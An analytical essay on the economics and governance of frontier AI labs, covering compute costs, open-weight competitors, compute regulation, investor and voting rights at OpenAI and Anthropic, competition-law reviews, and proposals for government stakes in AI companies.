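A lab willing to stay several months behind the leaders needs much less money than they do. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, matching GPT-5's score from eight months earlier. If Anthropic's 2025 compute bill was $7.3 billion, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than about $730 million. Many more investors and governments can provide that much, so such a lab has more potential sponsors and depends less on each.

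A lab still needs a powerful sponsor when models become easy to reproduce. Sequoia Capital's 2025 article *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes a group of new labs, including DeepSeek, SSI and Thinking Machines, that presented talent, rather than computing power, as their advantage. But it also says that a very rich company or individual backs each of the AI labs.

A frontier lab runs the risk that rivals will match its new model before the model has paid for itself. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after serving costs, until a cheaper model matches it and its earnings fall to zero.

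| Invented example | Development cost | Earned before rivals match it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lead | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion loss |
| Eight-month lead | $3 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion gain |
| Four-month lead, half the cost | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion gain |

The model breaks even after six months at the full development cost and after three months at half that cost. In both profitable cases the lab earns 33 cents on each dollar of development cost, because the lead and the cost both halve. A shrinking lead therefore hurts a lab only if its costs fall more slowly.

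The leading labs' costs aren't shrinking, because the labs use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. The compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic are at least tripling each year. A lab in the second row needs $3 billion up front but can repay it and fund part of the next model itself. A lab in the first row needs another $1 billion from outsiders for every model it builds, so it can never live on its own revenue.

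The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because customers don't all leave on the day a rival catches up. If the model earned another $100 million a month for a year after its four-month lead ended, it would make an overall gain of $200 million. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter Kimi K3 came out, so many customers evidently thought its models were worth the extra money. The strength of OpenAI's models explains that quarter's slower growth at least as well as open weights do.

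The pressure on AI labs may grow as their models become easier to reproduce. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its money. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at DeepSeek's advertised price. A customer who needs only those tasks has little reason to pay about 45 times as much. Anthropic can keep its margins on work that the cheaper model gets wrong, so it has to keep finding such work.

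### Do the largest spenders keep the lead?

Pilz and colleagues expected the biggest spenders to stay ahead as greater efficiency eventually brought each capability to smaller labs. They separate an access effect, by which a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys more performance. If $10 million buys next year what $100 million buys today, a lab with $100 million will by then have a better model.

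The record since 2023 mostly supports this. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American, and American labs have had by far the most compute. The followers have stayed several months behind, as one would expect if everyone benefits from better algorithms and the spending gap stays roughly constant. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the spending gap has stayed roughly constant.

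Grok 4 suggests that more training compute doesn't always produce a better model. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, xAI used more compute to train it than OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored higher a month later. A lab also needs experiments to learn how to use a big training run well, so its total compute is probably a better predictor of how good its models will be than the size of its largest run.

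Pilz and colleagues also allowed for performance ceilings. Once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, further spending gains the leader very little, and followers catch up. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern well. It caught up on web pages, where users may hardly notice further improvement, but fell far short in research mathematics, where much improvement is still possible. The largest spenders still have the most capable models, but their lead is worth less on ordinary work than it was.

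American export controls on chips could widen the gap again. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Chinese labs will narrow it within two or three years, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be growing. But Chinese labs can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and domestic production should eventually improve.

### What is left for governments to control

If models are easy to copy, a government that wants to control AI has to choose carefully what it regulates. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for regulating computing power. It is detectable because large data centres use a great deal of electricity, excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes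 most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The researchers rate algorithms and finished models much lower on most of these properties.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Medium | High |

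Most of the paper's ratings for compute have held up. TSMC is still so important that Anthropic lists it as a vulnerability, even though Google's and Amazon's chips have given labs alternatives to Nvidia's designs. But compute looks harder for outsiders to measure than the paper suggests. Epoch AI's count of the chips in use is uncertain by millions, and its figure for GPT-5's training compute is a guess. A government could get more accurate figures by requiring cloud companies and labs to report their use, which is one of the paper's proposals.

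The ratings for trained models now look too high. A model is excludable only while its owner guards the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. After that, no authority could recall the copies or stop the people who had them from removing the safeguards. Concentration has also fallen, as several Chinese labs have published models close to the frontier.

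Controlling chips therefore gives a government more power over who trains the next frontier model, and who can serve it to millions of people, than over who can use last year's capabilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. Running such a small model doesn't require a large data centre that a government could detect. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported using GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

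Rules aimed at labs have a similar gap. The White House's voluntary review of cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A lab with an office, staff and American customers has to take such a review seriously, but the review can't control a model that is already on thousands of hard drives. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to other countries as a hedge against another withdrawal like the one in June 2026, though they warn that this hedge is also politically exposed.

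This makes government permission more valuable to a leading lab. Suppose a licensing office takes four months to approve the $3 billion model with the eight-month lead, and rivals keep working in the meantime. The lab then has only four months to earn high margins, and its $1 billion gain becomes a $1 billion loss. The wait for approval delays the capability's arrival by a few months at most, but that is enough to make the model unprofitable for the lab.

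## Contracts, voting rights and competition law

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, but the Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the directors. Private rules can therefore prevent a backer's investment from giving it formal power. It is less clear whether they can stop a backer from controlling a lab that needs its computers, because a cloud company can put pressure on a lab without voting.

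A backer can have up to six kinds of right, and a single deal often combines several.

| Right | What it lets a backer do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | Receive part of the profits, or of the price if someone buys the company | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve or block large changes | One vote for each Anthropic share sold to the public |
| Board seat | See confidential plans and, with the other directors, hire or dismiss the chief executive | The Anthropic directors whom a trust elects |
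| Exclusivity | Keep the lab from buying from the backer's rivals, or selling through them | Microsoft's former position as OpenAI's only cloud provider |
| Technology licence | Use the lab's models in its own products for the life of the contract | Microsoft's licence until 2032 |
| Revenue share | Receive part of the lab's sales, even when the lab loses money | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030 |

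Under company law, only votes and board seats give a backer control. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft puts its interest in OpenAI at about 25%. It accounts for this interest using the equity method, which companies apply when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. Microsoft also says its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership share, so the 25% doesn't show what it would receive in one.

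### How Microsoft traded control for money

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and its cloud service, Azure, became the only one OpenAI could run on, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The arrangement came under strain when OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could provide.

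As an unusual protection for OpenAI, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's new technology once the lab reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that point. Fortune (2025) describes this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

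The two companies have since rewritten their agreement twice. The terms below come mainly from their joint statements (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | Original arrangement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying computing | Only from Microsoft, with exceptions by 2025 | From anyone; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | From anyone |
| Selling through other clouds | No | Yes, except models that developers build into their own software | Yes, but products normally ship first on Azure |
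| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ends at AGI | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Irrelevant to the licence and the payments |
| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | OpenAI's payments end when the panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

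In return for these freedoms, OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI can now buy from other cloud providers, but it has already committed much of its future spending to Microsoft.

The April 2026 changes followed a February deal between OpenAI and Amazon. Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft said publicly that its agreements had always allowed for such collaborations, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft stock in focus as OpenAI deal gets reworked*. Privately, it was considering suing for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI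 deal* (2026), which carried the Financial Times' report. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, notes that Microsoft never took legal action.

Instead, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales and had the AGI clause removed. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with its position told the Financial Times. OpenAI lost its strongest threat against Microsoft through the deal.

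Microsoft's revenue share from OpenAI is 20%, according to a person familiar with the matter, but neither company has confirmed the figure. The share also applies to sales through other clouds. At that rate, if a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Amazon, Microsoft gets $20, although Amazon sold and ran them. These payments leave OpenAI with less money for other suppliers, but Microsoft can't use its right to them to forbid anything.

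Microsoft also had a lot to lose from a lawsuit. OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of its revenue in the year to June 2026, about 7% of the total, and $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11%. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from PC Windows licences and Surface devices combined. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

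Microsoft's licence is still valuable, though it covers less than it did. Under the October agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to the models' weights and architecture, and to the code for running and adapting them, until 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, were to end by 2030. In April, OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Microsoft can therefore keep running OpenAI's models after a quarrel, but would find it harder to train their successors. The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

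### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have fewer rights in Anthropic's technology than Microsoft has in OpenAI's. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, compared the Microsoft and Amazon deals shortly before the April amendment. It found that Anthropic had given Amazon no technology rights like Microsoft's, and that no revenue-sharing terms had been widely reported. Anthropic pays Amazon a fee only on the sales that Amazon makes, whereas OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its direct sales.

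Anthropic's agreements also limit how much of the company its backers can own. Hindustan Times reports that the limit is 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. In October 2026 Amazon held roughly 9%, plus notes convertible into about another 11%, so converting all the notes would take it well past its limit.

These ceilings give Anthropic little protection, since each investor can waive its own. They probably benefit the investors, who may want to stay below a level that brings legal duties. Google's ceiling is just under 15%, which is a threshold in both Delaware's takeover law and Britain's merger guidance, though that may not be why the ceiling was set there.

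An investor's voting power depends more on the type of shares it holds than on the size of its stake. Anthropic created a class of shares for strategic partners, Class N, that carries no general voting rights, so Google could own 14% of the company in Class N shares and have no say in a general vote.

BCLP thinks that technical dependence will outlast contractual dependence, because companies can renegotiate a licence but would still have to do the engineering needed to move a model to another supplier's chips. Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that contracts can be renegotiated when they amended theirs four days after BCLP published its argument. The claim about chips is too strong for Anthropic, which already runs its models on several kinds.

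### Who appoints the directors

Mohamed (2025) reported in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* that the OpenAI Foundation still controls OpenAI Group, the company that investors own. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, said that the Foundation alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. Microsoft therefore can't outvote the Foundation by buying more shares. The weakness of this arrangement is that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they were largely supervising themselves.

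Anthropic divides the same power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their task is to keep it to its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of share in the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
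| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share decides the other three, because it outweighs all the Class A shares combined, which have 49.9% of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. Four of the seven founders can therefore settle any general vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion. All seven together own only about 10% of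 it, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

A hostile buyer who bought every Class A share still could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. This protection matters more since the listing, because anyone can now buy the shares. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Outside investors can no longer form even a simple majority on general matters unless the founders agree.

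The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic also uses a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling holder to put his sister Daniela, the company's president, on its board nominations committee. The founders and the trust can check each other to some extent, but neither has to answer to outside investors.

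Under the prospectus, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' share is gone, which slows any attempt to replace the board. If someone outside the trust acquires the Class T share, the directors must still follow the company's public-benefit rules. These governance provisions do not require Google to deliver chips on time.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board tested the value of its formal control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the right to do this, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

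Within three days Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new research group, along with any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow. The board gave way and reinstated Altman as chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Nobody overruled the directors, but the company they controlled was about to lose almost all its staff. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's existing models and the money to pay everyone's salaries. By the withdrawal test, OpenAI stood to lose nearly all its researchers and would have needed years to replace them, while the researchers might have been back at work within weeks.

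Microsoft's power is difficult to separate from the staff's. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that his dismissal put at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable, because few other companies could have given so many researchers enough computing power to continue their work. But the offer would have given Microsoft little influence if the staff had been unwilling to leave.

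The directors did win some concessions through their formal power. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of the events. Microsoft gained only a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

If Anthropic's researchers left en masse, they could move to Amazon or Google, but neither company appears to have a licence like Microsoft's from OpenAI that would let them continue working on Claude there. They would have to train a new model from scratch, which would give Anthropic's board more time to hold out. Microsoft's licence may have mattered more in 2023 than its share of OpenAI's profits, and the lack of such a licence is probably Anthropic's best contractual protection.

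### What the competition authorities found

Competition law can restrain a backer even when its contract with the lab does not. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had combinations of equity, revenue shares, exclusivity and rights to be consulted, and that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

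The staff worried that the partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it costlier for the labs to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lacked. The report was a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, so it required no changes to the contracts.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether it could review the deals as mergers. It can do so only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, or moves from influence to control, and if the business is large enough in Britain. The CMA took none of the three cases further.

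| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but this had not grown into control |

The CMA looked closely at Microsoft's part in Altman's return. It also considered changes in January 2025 that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. Its legal conclusion about control therefore depended partly on OpenAI's access to other suppliers.

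The CMA would find it hard to repeat its reasoning in the Amazon case. Britain's sales threshold was £70 million then and is £100 million now. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would pass the new threshold if just half a percent of that came from Britain. The CMA would still need a new deal to review, such as one that gave Amazon more influence.

A fourth CMA case is directly relevant to the events of 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI lab, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company, and cleared it in September because Inflection was a weak competitor. If Microsoft tried to hire OpenAI's staff today, the CMA could investigate and could hardly clear the deal for the same reason, though the researchers might have moved long before it reached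 a decision.

Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI ended through bargaining, without an order from any competition authority. The authorities may still have had some effect, since a company under investigation has reason to avoid looking like an owner. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the CMA consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Such rules could help labs more than a merger review if they made it cheaper to change suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that its ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

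### Are the rules worth anything without other suppliers?

Anthropic is the strongest case for treating private rules as decisive. Its suppliers have invested tens of billions of dollars but appoint none of its directors. Its trustees have no shares to protect, and its founders can outvote everyone else. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to change its chief executive or grant a licence to Claude, it would have to ask people it can't replace.

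The opposing view is that these people would have to accept Amazon's terms if it were the only supplier. Suppose Amazon offered extra chips in exchange for a licence to Claude's weights. As in the withdrawal test, Anthropic's answer would depend on how soon it could get the same chips elsewhere. If the wait were long, even directors loyal to Anthropic's mission might decide that falling behind would harm the mission more than the licence would. Accepting the offer would break no rule, and the trust would have no obvious reason to remove them.

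OpenAI's history fits this second view fairly well. In 2023 the board had full authority, but the company relied on a single compute supplier, and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman failed within a week. By 2026 OpenAI had several suppliers, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in exchange for better terms elsewhere in the contract. Microsoft's contractual rights were also worth less once OpenAI could use other suppliers.

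But the second view gives too little weight to how long voting rights last. A chip shortage eases when someone builds more data centres, while a backer with a board majority keeps that majority until it chooses to sell. OpenAI relied almost completely on Microsoft for several years, but Microsoft never gained the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, so the lab was free to sign with other suppliers when they became available. Google, by contrast, bought DeepMind in 2014 and decides whose chips it uses, however many other companies have chips for sale. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to press reports.

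## Governments as investors, lenders and hosts

A government can buy shares in a lab, guarantee its loans or provide land and electricity, much as a private backer can. But it also writes the laws the lab works under, so a lab that turns down a government's offer has to consider whether the government might treat it worse in other matters.

Public support makes a state a sponsor only when officials can choose who gets it. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI, but any company that met the conditions could have claimed it, so officials would have had little chance to make demands. They have more chance to do so when the government buys shares or provides loans or guarantees, because each deal has to be negotiated.

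### Who pays in America, China, the Gulf and Europe

Labs everywhere buy chips from the same few companies or their imitators, so the cost of reaching the frontier is similar wherever a lab is based. The amount of private money available to labs varies much more by location.

American labs have needed the least public money. Foreign state funds have joined their funding rounds, but as small shareholders. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds in under a year, according to Chong in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. At the listing price, its stake was worth about $15 billion, or 1% of the company. GIC also says it helped with Anthropic's infrastructure and expansion abroad, but a 1% holder is easy to replace. Some of the largest American public pension plans also stand to profit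 from Anthropic, as Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, though no government negotiated for a share.

Chinese labs have a wider mix of backers. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023 with its own profits. Zhipu took money from several cities' investment funds, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu, before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax listed the same week. Each listing raised roughly $600 million, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic's brought in. This difference helps explain why city funds matter more to Chinese labs than they would to American ones.

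Chinese officials can also influence AI labs without investing in them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, which had no known state shareholder, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek seems to have felt pressure to do so without being offered any money. The runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia's chips. Local governments have also offered to halve the power bills of data centres, on the condition that they use Chinese chips.

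The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy but no frontier lab, so they invest in American labs and offer to host their data centres. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. In a July 2025 memo to staff published by Wired, Dario Amodei worried that the promise of money in future rounds would give Gulf investors some soft power over Anthropic. The documented concessions, however, were made by the Gulf side. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. The US government could get these terms because the Gulf needed American chips.

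Europe's best-known lab, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Most of it came from ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and France's public investment bank also invested. European governments also pay for shared supercomputers, and Mistral used Italy's Leonardo for its first model. These supercomputers suit research better than frontier training. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, while Anthropic was probably using the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025. Labs also have to apply for time on these supercomputers and can't use them to serve paying customers at scale.

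| Place | Who pays for the leading labs | Public support | Best-documented influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private investors, suppliers and public shareholders | Little direct funding so far | None through ownership of a lab |
| China | Parent companies, private and city funds, public shareholders | Shares and cheap power | Officials pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips |
| The Gulf | State funds, which invest mainly in foreign labs | Minority stakes and data-centre sites | Washington won concessions from the investors |
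| Europe | Private investors, with some public money | Shares and time on public computers | Mistral helped shape its governments' position on AI rules |

The last entry refers to the autumn of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding European rules for the most general AI models after Mistral had lobbied against them. A government with only one promising lab has a strong reason to listen to it. States provide relatively more money where private capital is scarcer, but this money has given them surprisingly little control.

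### The dispute over a federal guarantee

OpenAI came closest to seeking a large public commitment in November 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. She said a federal backstop, or guarantee, would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against its equipment.

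The reaction was hostile, and Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that America had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

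The distinction between guarantees for chip factories and for data centres is weaker than Altman made it sound. A guarantee for a chip factory would go to the company that owns it, but OpenAI would benefit from the extra supply of chips. However, a chip maker can sell to anyone, so a factory guarantee would give officials less power over OpenAI than a guarantee of OpenAI's own debts.

A federal guarantee lets a lab borrow at a lower interest rate. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $100 billion and lenders charge 8.5%. The lenders think the lab has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year and expect to lose 60% of their money if it does, so they need 3 percentage points of interest to cover average losses. With a guarantee, the government would bear those losses and lenders would accept 5.5%, which would save the lab $3 billion a year in interest.

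| Invented example: $100 billion of debt | Interest rate | Interest per year | Expected annual cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 8.5% | $8.5 billion | None |
| Free guarantee | 5.5% | $5.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Guarantee with a fee of 2% a year | 5.5% | $5.5 billion, plus a $2 billion fee | $1 billion |

A free guarantee saves the lab $3 billion a year and leaves taxpayers with an expected loss of the same size. A 3% fee would cancel the lab's saving, but the lab might still want the guarantee because it could then borrow much more, as with Broadcom's backstop.

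A government that guarantees a company's loans can ask for more than a fee. When Congress agreed in 1979 to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans to the car maker Chrysler, it required about $2 billion of concessions from the company's workers, banks and other partners. The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and later sold them for $311 million. Officials might want an AI lab to reserve computing for public agencies, promise to build domestically or accept a government veto over a foreign takeover. They would get the best terms before signing, because withdrawing the guarantee afterwards would break a promise to the lenders as well as to the lab.

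Anthropic already has guarantees from Broadcom and Google, so it has little reason to accept such terms. A federal guarantee would matter most to a lab whose suppliers could not guarantee any more.

### How Washington came to own a tenth of Intel

The main precedent for a public stake in an AI company is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Under an agreement with the Commerce Department dated August 22, 2025, the government paid about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, largely with money it had already promised (Intel, 2025). Intel says that $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip making, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Some reports put the price at $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

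The government has very little formal say in Intel's decisions. Its stake carries no board seat or right to special information, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). It does have one protection, the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip-making business, according to the news outlet SAN.

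Shortly before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump then told reporters he had suggested Intel "should pay us 10%" and that the company had agreed. Board papers made public through a shareholder lawsuit suggest Intel felt it had little choice. According to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, the papers record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should weigh the benefits of a friend in the administration, including help with finding customers.

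These papers are second-hand accounts of what officials told one executive, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025) reports that Tan also said, in a video the Commerce Department published, that he didn't need the grant. If he meant it, the unpaid $5.7 billion can't have been the government's only leverage. The board apparently had to consider what else officials could do for or against Intel.

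The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in Delaware in March 2026, naming defendants including Tan and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He accuses Tan and the board of breaching their duties to shareholders, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026). The Commerce Department moved the case to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). If Paisner wins, boards will have a stronger reason to refuse such deals. The stake has been very profitable so far. It was worth $36 billion by April 2026, and Trump now puts the gain at about $60 billion.

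A government stake can also hurt a company's business. Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt sales abroad and limit future grants. The risk to foreign sales might be greater for a frontier lab, because a foreign ministry that sends its documents to an American model would probably worry about who owns the lab.

### Shares offered before the government asks

OpenAI has offered shares on its own initiative. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other companies that use AI, and could pay out its returns to citizens. On June 5 Trump confirmed that his officials were considering ways to give the public "pieces" of AI companies, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The companies would donate the shares, and households might receive a dividend. That week Senator Bernie Sanders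 proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, drawing on the Financial Times, says that by July Altman had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, provided that Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and other leading developers gave it the same share. The proposal was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

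OpenAI would have given the shares away, so this was not a request for public money. The shares were worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation then, and would be worth about $62 billion at the valuation it is seeking now. The second figure is about three times the $20 billion it has struggled to raise this autumn. If OpenAI had needed the government's money, it would have tried to sell the shares.

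The more likely return was goodwill. Engadget notes that the administration had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Intel's experience suggested that the president treats a company better once the government profits from it. The condition that every rival take part also fits this explanation, since all the labs would give up the same share and none could gain an advantage by refusing. Altman's plan would have made it more awkward for Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration, to refuse.

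But Altman may have had other reasons too. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that he first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in 2025, well before the disputes over releasing models. He calls it the best way to share AI's gains, and OpenAI faces widespread fears that AI will take people's jobs. The offer can be sincere and also help OpenAI in Washington.

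A stake of 5% in each lab would give the government a reason to want the industry to prosper, but it could also make officials slower to impose a costly safety rule. A larger stake in only one lab would be worse for the others, because their regulator would own part of a competitor. In the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin describes a similar conflict in military purchasing, where it is unclear who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a rival offers a better price. Sanders's version would go much further by giving the government half of the voting shares, and so a real say in running the labs.

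No frontier lab is known to have given the government shares. Altman's fund would probably require legislation, and the talks were at an early stage when the press reported them in July. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalise the labs but "might" take stakes in them.

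In October Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Those shares would be worth about $70 billion at Anthropic's early-December value. The percentage matches Altman's, but the US government would get neither the shares nor a say in how Anthropic spends the money. Anthropic can afford to give up that much because it doesn't need the shares to raise cash.

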